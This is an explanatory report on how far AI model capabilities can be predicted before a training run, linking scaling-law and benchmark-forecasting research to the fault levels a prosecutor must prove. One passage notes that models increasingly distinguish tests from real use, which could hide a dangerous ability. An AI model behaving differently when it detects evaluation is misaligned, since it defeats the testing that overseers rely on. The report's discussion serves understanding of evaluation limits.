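# Whether AI capabilities can be predicted before a training run, and what that means for criminal liability

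## Training runs, capabilities and what a prosecutor must prove

A training run is a long computation that produces an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, by adjusting billions of numbers (the model's weights) until the model does well on its training data. The developer decides what goes into the run but learns much of what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. Some legislators now want to make certain outcomes a crime. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that its sponsors announced in the US Congress in September 2026, would set prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office. For a serious crime, a prosecutor normally has to prove that the accused knew the fact that makes the conduct criminal, or consciously took the risk that it was true. Whether a developer can be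 in that state of mind before training starts depends on how well anyone can predict what a model will be able to do.

In a hypothetical case, a statute forbids anyone to build an AI system that can break into protected computer networks without human help. A company starts training a new model on 1 March and finishes in June. In July, the company's testers give the model a command line and several days, and it gets into three of five mock hospital networks. The company has not released the model, and nobody has come to harm. A prosecutor who charges the head of research can prove the model's ability from the testers' logs. It is harder to prove whether, on 1 March, she wanted such a model, knew the run would produce one, saw a serious chance that it would, or never considered the possibility.

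### What the company settles before the run

Developers build a model in stages, which overlap in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, gives the usual order. Staff first collect and clean the data, and can filter out material that contains dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the developer then feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

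Post-training then refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on examples from a chosen domain. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and a program can often grade the outputs for mathematics and code. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Pre-training and post-training together make up the training run. Engineers then connect the model to tools and to "scaffolding", software that lets it plan, keep notes and act on a computer.

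By 1 March, the head of research has chosen the architecture (the design of the network), the number of weights, most of the data and a budget of chips and days. These choices can also be evidence of what she had in mind. For example, a company that bought a large collection of working break-in code for its training data will struggle to present the July result as a surprise. On 1 March, post-training is at most a plan, because what the company does in May depends on what its tests show in April. This gap matters more than it used to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and longer initial training. A forecast made on 1 March therefore has to cover some decisions that nobody has made yet.

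What the testers find in July also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that people use to bring out what a model can do. The new model may give only a vague answer to a single question about a network, yet the same weights may break into that network when given a command line, a memory file, and time to reason through each step and start again after a failure. The statement "the model can break into networks" is therefore incomplete until someone adds how often, with what tools and against what defences. A capability here means something a model can do at a stated level of success under stated test conditions.

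### Loss, benchmark score and real-world capability

Predicting AI progress can mean predicting any of three quantities, and some are much more relevant to a criminal charge than others.

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives about 2.30. If the new model's average loss is 1.9 and its predecessor's was 2.0, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token has risen from about 13.5% to about 15%. Engineers care about a change like that, but loss doesn't measure whether a model can break into a computer network.

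A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This is much closer to what the invented statute forbids, though finding a flaw is only part of breaking into a network.

A model with real-world capability could, for example, get into a working hospital's network while its security staff are watching and responding. The report describes an "evaluation gap" between tests and this kind of performance. Scores often seem to overstate practical usefulness because some tests are out of date or cover a narrow range of tasks, and sometimes the test questions have leaked into the training data. Testers can also miss an ability if they elicit it poorly, and models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use, which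 could let a dangerous ability go undetected.

Even after training, a developer may be unable to tell whether a model has an ability listed in the statute. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. General strength is not enough to show that a model has a specific ability, since current systems do very well on some hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. A head of research may correctly predict that the next model will be better overall and still be wrong about the listed ability. So even if developers can predict loss accurately, that would not by itself establish that they can predict whether a training run will result in a crime.

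### The parts of a crime

Lawyers divide an offence into elements. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal codes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, recognises three kinds: conduct, attendant circumstances and results. In the crime of selling stolen goods, selling is the conduct and the fact that the goods are stolen is a circumstance. In homicide, the death is a result. In the invented case, the conduct is running the training, and the model's ability is most naturally a result, because the model does not yet exist on 1 March. If the statute had instead forbidden *releasing* a model with the ability, the ability would be a circumstance, because the model would already have it, and the company could discover it, when the company acted.

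The prosecutor must also prove that the accused had the required state of mind, known as mens rea or the fault element, when they acted. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to AI and criminal liability for practising lawyers, describes mens rea as the defendant's state of mind "at the time of the act". If the head of research lacked the required state of mind in March, what the testers learn in July cannot make up for it.

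The rule restricts the prosecutor less than it first seems to, because training takes months. If a test in May shows that the model can break into networks and the defendant orders the run to continue, she does so knowing the result. A legislature could also forbid keeping such a model, and the code treats possession as an act once a person has been aware of their control for long enough to end it. Either route avoids the need to prove fault on 1 March. But a law meant to stop people from starting dangerous runs requires fault at the start.

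Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* defines four levels of fault. The definitions below are for an element that is a result, with what each would mean for the head of research.

| Level | Definition | On 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to cause the result. | She ordered the run in order to get a model that breaks into networks. |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain. | She wanted a good programming assistant, but had no real doubt that it would also be able to break in. |
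| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, and doing so is a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct. | She saw a serious chance of it and went ahead without good reason. |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to perceive it is a gross deviation from reasonable care. | It never occurred to her, and it should have. |

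A person acts knowingly with respect to a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. Even to act purposely, they need only be aware of the circumstance, or believe or hope that it exists.

Under the code, the prosecutor must prove fault for each material element separately. Proving that the head of research knew she was training a model does not establish that she knew what it would be able to do. If the statute names no level of fault, recklessness is enough. If it names one without saying which element it applies to, that level applies to all of them, so a ban on "knowingly building" a system with a listed ability would ordinarily require proof that the defendant knew the system would have that ability, as well as that she was building it. The code allows liability without fault for minor offences that it calls violations, and under other statutes where the legislature plainly intended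 it.

The Model Penal Code has no legal force unless a legislature enacts it. Scott England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose fault provisions it influenced, and finds that its rule for offences that don't specify a fault level has caused problems in those states' case law. New Hampshire's legislature adopted the code's four fault levels in its *General Requirements of Culpability*, which apply to every felony and misdemeanour. Congress never enacted the code, so a federal AI offence would depend on its own wording and on how federal courts interpreted it. According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require that the defendant acted "knowingly", meaning that they were aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal.

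Other legal systems have similar steps. English law uses intention where the code uses purpose, and also includes knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Civil-law systems, such as those of continental Europe, use slightly different categories. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, distinguishes direct intent from *dolus eventualis*, the lowest form of intent, in which a person foresees the likely result and carries on regardless. The next step down is conscious negligence, where the person foresees that the result could happen but does not accept that it will. The lowest is unconscious negligence, where the person does not foresee the result but was capable of doing so. Recklessness in the American sense overlaps with both *dolus eventualis* and conscious negligence. On Sachoulidou's account, every step depends on what the person could foresee, so none covers a result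 that nobody could have predicted.

### Two ways to draw the line

The statute in the invented case creates a capability-defined offence, meaning that what it prohibits depends on what the system can do. A legislature could instead create a compute-defined offence by forbidding any training run that uses more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

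A developer can calculate a model's training compute before starting. The European Union already relies on this for a regulatory duty, though not for a crime. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and the company must notify the European Commission. *Recital 112* of the Act says that companies allocate computing resources in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

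The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to make the estimate before the large pre-training run begins, and offer two ways to do it. For a common type of language model, compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (weights, in effect) and D is the number of training tokens. If the company in the invented case plans 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, C comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other method starts from the hardware:

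C = N × L × H × U,

the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. Twenty thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of it for 52 days, also give about 3.6 × 10²⁵. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way, and the planned run is over the threshold even at the bottom of that range.

The first estimate of training compute may turn out too low, because post-training and generating private training data both add to the total. This is a minor problem for an offence defined by compute, since the developer controls how much compute it uses and can stop as the total approaches the limit. Developers have no equivalent running measure of capability. They can test a half-trained model, but each test covers only the abilities that testers thought to look for, using the elicitation methods they thought to try.

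However, compute is only a proxy for the capabilities that worry legislators. *Recital 111*, in Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, treats it as one of several "relevant approximations" for capability, and acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market. A compute threshold can also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the EU threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between compute and capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have used it to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. A compute limit could therefore criminalize people whose models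 are harmless by current standards and miss someone who built a dangerous model with little compute.

A capability-defined offence targets the right thing, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone came to harm. Sachoulidou discusses offences of this general type, which punish the creation of a danger, as a way to compensate for the unpredictability of AI systems. They remove the need to trace an injury to a particular person's act. But where the law defines the danger by what a model can do, and requires fault about that, unpredictability becomes a problem again when the prosecutor has to prove fault.

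The EU's approach falls between the two designs. The legal category is "high-impact capabilities", and compute only raises a presumption that a model has them, which a company may try to rebut. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company doing so should submit what it knows about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, including forecast benchmark scores "based on scaling analyses". A regulator is therefore already prepared to consider predictions of capability as evidence, though a criminal court would consider them for a different purpose, with somebody's liberty at stake and the burden of proof on the prosecution.

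According to Just Security, the unpredictability of generative AI arguably protects developers from liability for the harm their models cause where the law requires them to have acted knowingly or wilfully. The strength of that protection depends partly on how well a developer can forecast the results of a training run before it starts, and it may differ between loss, benchmark scores and real-world abilities. The legal question is which of the four levels of fault, if any, a prosecutor can prove using a forecast of that quality.

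## Scaling laws: how training loss is forecast

Loss is the easiest of the three quantities to predict, because it falls along a fairly smooth curve as models grow. A developer trains a series of small models, usually of one design and on one mix of data, and records the final loss of each. The developer then fits a formula to the results and uses it to predict the loss at the size of the planned run. Researchers call this formula a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope of the curve can differ between experimental settings.

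### The formula and its origin

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) introduced the approach that later work on language models followed. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that the model had enough data and training.

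Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the form that most later work uses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (P in the compute formula of the previous section) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since many different words could follow "the patient was". The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The constants E, A, B, α and β all come from the fit.

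The two teams disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. To test their recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly weight adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made the results of shorter runs worse than they could have been. A scaling law can therefore fit the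 data closely over many orders of magnitude and still lead developers to choose the wrong model size.

### A worked example

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size they give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
= 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163
≈ 1.94.

Splitting ten times the compute evenly multiplies both N and D by √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is then 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86. The typical probability the model gives the right token rises from about 14.4% to 15.5%.

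None of the formula's two inputs and five constants represents a particular ability, subject, task or tool. The average loss also hides differences between kinds of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models and tracked how the gaps between test sets change with scale. They note that a clean trend on an aggregate test set can obscure these gaps. Code for attacking networks would probably be a tiny share of any general test set, so a model could become much better at predicting such code with hardly any effect on the average.

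Even the loss forecast is less certain than two decimal places suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They got noticeably different constants, including a floor (E) of 1.82. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. This also explained some implausibly narrow error margins, which would have required about 600,000 training runs to justify. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added a further error. Here is the worked example under each set of constants:

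| Constants | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original fit, rounded | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Original fit, unrounded | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Re-estimate | 1.97 | 1.92 |

For the larger model, the loss predicted by the unrounded original and the re-estimate differs by about 0.07, roughly the reduction expected from ten times the compute. The advice on how to split the compute budget between parameters and training tokens was more reliable. The corrected fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this guidance still held under a range of deliberate changes to the analysis.

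### How far and how accurately

Practice has improved since then. The best public test comes from Marin, a team that trains open models and registered its forecast in advance. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for one of the smaller models in the series, the team predicted the final loss of a run with 25 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. If the same ratio held for the invented company's planned run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, smaller runs totaling about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to forecast its loss. Whether it would hold is very uncertain, because the planned run is 360 times larger than the one Marin predicted.

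The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the same kind of law to models of particle-physics data and predicted the loss of five later models with an average error of 0.26%. Those five models used up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit.

Percentages like these make forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because most of the loss is the floor. In the worked example, someone who predicted no improvement from ten times the compute would be wrong by only about 4%. An error of 0.2% is still good by this standard, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports an error of roughly 8% for a law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and tested on models up to 20 times larger. The paper describes this as a clean transfer, although 8% of a loss of 1.9 is about 0.15, twice the gain from ten times the compute.

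Part of the difference comes from how carefully the small models are tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, tried at each model size. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings, so a badly tuned one gives a misleading point on the curve. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

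*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that this happens because uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast reaches. Suppose the true β is 0.02 lower than the fitted one, which is about the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues found, and everything else in the fit is right. With 100 times more data, the forecast data term will be too small by a factor of 100^0.02, or about 10%. With 10,000 times more, it will be too small by about 20%. The floor is also uncertain, and the formula itself is still open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement and tests it against the Hoffmann form on runs of up to 25 billion parameters.

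### When the curve moves

All of these forecasts assume that the large run differs from the small ones only in scale. Changing the data mix breaks that assumption. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their constants were specific to their training set and their way of dividing text into tokens. Some features do carry over to other data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on computer code, and found nearly the same best split of compute between model size and amount of data. But *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, a particle-physics study from 2026, shows that the best split can also change with the data.

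*Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* reports that a different pre-training mix shifted the best use of extra compute from a balanced split between model size and data to one that strongly favoured more data. If the invented company adds a large collection of break-in code to its corpus, it can no longer rely on a curve fitted without that code. Lourie and colleagues also rely on an earlier finding that models with equal pre-training loss have equal capabilities, which holds only while the pre-training data stays fixed. If the data changes, models with the same loss may have different capabilities.

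Repeated data causes a different problem because the formula counts every token as new, while a developer that runs short of text and reuses it gets less from each additional pass. Hoffmann and colleagues claim consistency across datasets only for training that goes through the data no more than once. The law in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* accounts for up to 64 passes, but its error of about 8% comes from a mixture of fresh and repeated data.

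A new architecture or training recipe can move the whole curve. Kaplan and colleagues found that making a model of a given size deeper or wider changed the loss by only a few percent, but larger changes to the design or recipe can matter far more. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI company Magic, compares the company's recipe with four leading open models on held-out mathematics problems and reports that it reaches the same loss with 15 to 127 times less compute. However, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model, warns that the apparent benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as compute grows, so the team tests each change on a "ladder" of progressively larger models before adopting it.

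A developer usually knows when it has changed its data or design, and therefore when an old curve has become unreliable. It can then do new small runs and fit a new curve to them.

### Reinforcement learning has a different curve

Pre-training loss does not measure the effects of post-training, the source of much recent progress. A large part of that progress comes from reinforcement learning, and developers have been using more compute for it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, and that reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

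Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to look for a scaling law for this stage. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and fitted an S-shaped curve. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the loss formula, it is

R = R₀ + (K − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s).

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent on it, and K is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 61% for their best recipe on a model with 8 billion parameters. If such a model started at 25% and s were 2, it would reach 43% at M, 57% at three times M, and just under 61% at ten times M.

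The forecasts were accurate over a short range. The team used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to predict its course up to 100,000, and the measured results stayed close to the predicted curve. Three repeated runs suggested an error margin of about two percentage points on the ceiling. But the ceiling depended on the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one set of experiments, and some methods that looked better at first ended up worse.

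Timing is a bigger difficulty than accuracy for a forecast made on 1 March. Developers can fit a loss curve using small models before the large run starts, but Khatri and colleagues fitted each reinforcement-learning curve to the early part of the run they were forecasting, with the model and training data fixed. The invented company would not have that evidence until post-training was under way. It could study smaller models first, but Khatri and colleagues had left a law relating the results to model size and pre-training compute for future work.

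*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) addresses that problem with a joint law for the two stages. Its runs were too short to establish the ceiling, so it uses a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both a straight line and an S-shaped curve fitted its observed results well. It also fitted both to the first 200 training steps and extended them to step 350, less than twice as far. The choice between them matters much more over longer forecasts, where the S-shaped curve flattens and the straight line keeps rising. Microsoft AI reports gains close to a straight line over thousands of steps, so a developer cannot safely assume that progress will soon level off.

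Longer extrapolations are possible in some settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning outside language models, found that average reward did not improve smoothly. When the researchers measured performance with Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess, they could extrapolate it across two orders of magnitude of compute.

A pass rate measures capability more directly than loss does, but only for the kind of problem in the test. Khatri and colleagues drew their 1,000 main test questions from the same mathematics collection as the training questions. In runs that used small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while the pass rate on the main test kept improving. The team left training on multi-turn and agentic tasks to future work. Breaking into a network is such a task, because it takes many steps and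 the target responds to each one.

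## Experiments that forecast scores on particular tasks

Loss doesn't measure particular abilities, such as breaking into networks, so the closest developers can come to predicting one is to forecast a model's score on a test of it. Several teams have tried to predict large models' scores on such tests, which researchers call downstream tasks, by studying smaller models. The best forecasts come within two or three percentage points on familiar tests. Ordinary methods can miss by far more on tests that small models fail, and small models probably fail tests of many dangerous abilities.

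### Two-stage forecasts

One approach chains two predictions. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, applied it to multiple-choice tests. They defined a "task loss", which is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Task loss follows roughly the same formula as ordinary loss, with its own constants for each test, so the developer can predict it from model size and data. The second stage converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

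accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₀)))

T is the task loss and T₀ is its value halfway up the curve. Roughly speaking, b is the score of a model that guesses and a is the most a model can gain over guessing. k sets the curve's steepness and is negative because accuracy rises as task loss falls.

Errors in the first stage can grow in the second. Suppose a hypothetical test has four options per question, so b = 0.25 and a = 0.75, and let T₀ = 0.8 and k = −10. A predicted task loss of 0.90 gives a forecast of 45%. If the true task loss is 0.85, the model will score 53%. The first stage was off by 6%, about the average error Bhagia and colleagues reported for that stage, but the forecast score is off by 8 percentage points.

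Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict how two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight tests. Training the 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. All 16 small runs together used less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models. On four of the eight tests, the forecasts for both models were within two points of the actual scores. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, where they were off by about 17% of the actual score.

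The team had already left out two noisier tests, so the averages somewhat overstate the forecasts' accuracy. The more a small model's task loss varied over its last ten checkpoints (copies saved during training), the larger the forecast error for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which evaluates 465 models on 30 benchmarks, also reports a high correlation between a benchmark's noise and the error of scaling-law forecasts.

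### Fitting scores directly to compute

A developer can also skip the intermediate step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, propose a direct law in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*:

−ln Q = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each test. Q is the score adjusted for guessing, so that a model no better than chance gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose a model trained with 10²² FLOP has a Q of 30%, so −ln Q is about 1.20. If α is 0.2, ten times the compute divides −ln Q by 10^0.2, or 1.58, leaving 0.76, and Q rises to 47%. If α is really 0.15, Q rises to only 43%.

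Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the scaling law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The errors on two code-writing tests were 1.7 and 1.5 points, although the second error was still 13% of the score because the score was low.

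In a separate comparison on their own data, Krajewski and colleagues found that the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors compounding across the two stages. Bhagia and colleagues had found that predicting accuracy in a single step was worse, with an average error of over 30 points. The two teams used different curves and extrapolated over very different distances, and Krajewski and colleagues also dropped any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. I don't think either comparison shows which method is better for a long forecast.

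Changing the training data affected the results much more than changing the method did. When the same team trained models on C4, a collection of general web text, scores on code and mathematics fell to around chance, while general question-answering still improved smoothly. Like a scaling law for loss, a direct law holds only for the data mix used to train the models it was fitted to. It also covers only pre-training, and Krajewski and colleagues note that later training can change the scores.

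Some direct methods use more information than compute alone. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups a test's questions by difficulty, discards the groups with no predictable trend, extrapolates the rest separately and converts the result into a score for the whole test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, its predictions were off by 1.55 points on average and 2.68 at most. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) adds prompt length to compute, since a model often does better when the prompt contains more worked examples. Its law, fitted to 12 versions of two Llama-2 models, predicted the scores of the much larger Llama-2-70B to within about 3 points on three kinds of task, but it underestimated the common-sense score of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from another developer, by 26 points.

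### Forecasts made during the run

The formulas above all assume a particular shape of curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network to continue the curve. They trained it on 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tests. For a new run, the network takes the scores so far and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text. Averaging those probabilities into a single loss would discard information about which tokens the model predicts poorly.

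The network's average error on the 66 tests was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped (logistic) fit, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic fit an unfair advantage by supplying the model's true later loss. The network also produces a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%. These ranges are valuable for a court, which would need to know how far to trust a forecast. The study covered only classification tests, where the model picks from fixed answers.

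However, the network needs data from the first 20% of the run before it can forecast the rest. If the invented company's pre-training takes 52 days, its head of research would get this forecast after about ten days, too late for it to be evidence of what she knew on 1 March. She could still use it to decide whether to stop the run.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) need less of the run. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, they start from the idea that a model may fail to solve a problem and still give high probability to the right steps when it reads them in someone else's solution. Their method works as follows:

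1. Collect solutions to the test problems from human experts or strong models.
2. Run the developing model over each solution and record statistics at every token, such as whether the expert's next token is among the model's top five.
3. Average each statistic in several ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens. This produces 80 candidate measures, called proxy metrics.
4. Choose the proxy that extrapolates best within the early part of the run.
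5. Fit a curve from that proxy to the test score and extend it.

They tried this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using its first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into training. The typical (root-mean-square) error over ten tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The proxy forecast was off by only 0.1 points on MMLU, a broad exam, but by 6.9 on OpenBookQA, and one of the two simpler methods beat it on five of the ten tests.

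Patel and colleagues also used proxies and very small models to rank 25 sets of training data before any large run. The ranking agreed with the eventual one on more than 85% of pairs, using about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute. Such a ranking would help a developer choose its data, but not predict whether a model will pass a fixed score. The team did not test proxies on agentic tasks and left open whether the forecasts work across models of different sizes.

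Language models can also forecast training runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, with the settings and code. The researchers scored each forecast on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means perfect. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the scores dropped to 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

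### Tests that small models fail

When every small model scores near zero, the scores give a forecaster little information, because many very different curves fit them. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%.

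Their solution is to make the test easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, or hide some of its words, or let a stronger "teacher" model influence each token. They then fit a single curve to both compute and the amount of help. In its simplest form this is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)),

where H is the level of help and the three β constants come from the fit. The version they use adds a floor and a ceiling. Since more help has a similar effect to more compute, small models with help provide information about large models without it. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

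For the Qwen2.5 example, this reduced the error from 88 points to 3. Across the model families and tests in the study, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested the method on Delphi, the Marin series whose largest run had its loss forecast to within 0.2%. That run scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Although the loss forecast was extremely accurate, a standard fit to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the large run's compute, predicted a score 13 points too low, about half the true score. Adding runs of up to 10²² FLOP barely helped. The hinted forecast was within 3 points.

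The hinted method is the most promising of these for forecasting dangerous abilities, but it has demanding requirements. The Delphi forecast relied on a suitable teacher and on repeated training runs at most sizes. With only one run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs verified solutions to every problem, and its authors have not yet tried it on safety tests or multi-step tasks. They suggest that a hint for a multi-step task could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish.

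### How often single tests follow a curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On each of the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to predict, or showed no trend.

The 39% figure depends on a fairly strict standard. A test counted as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. An S-shaped improvement counted as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, although Bhagia and colleagues had some success with that shape. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the best current method would fail, but it does show that a developer can't assume a usable trend for a test that nobody has studied.

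Small changes to the set-up could also reverse a result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question-answering. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to reach good scores sooner, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

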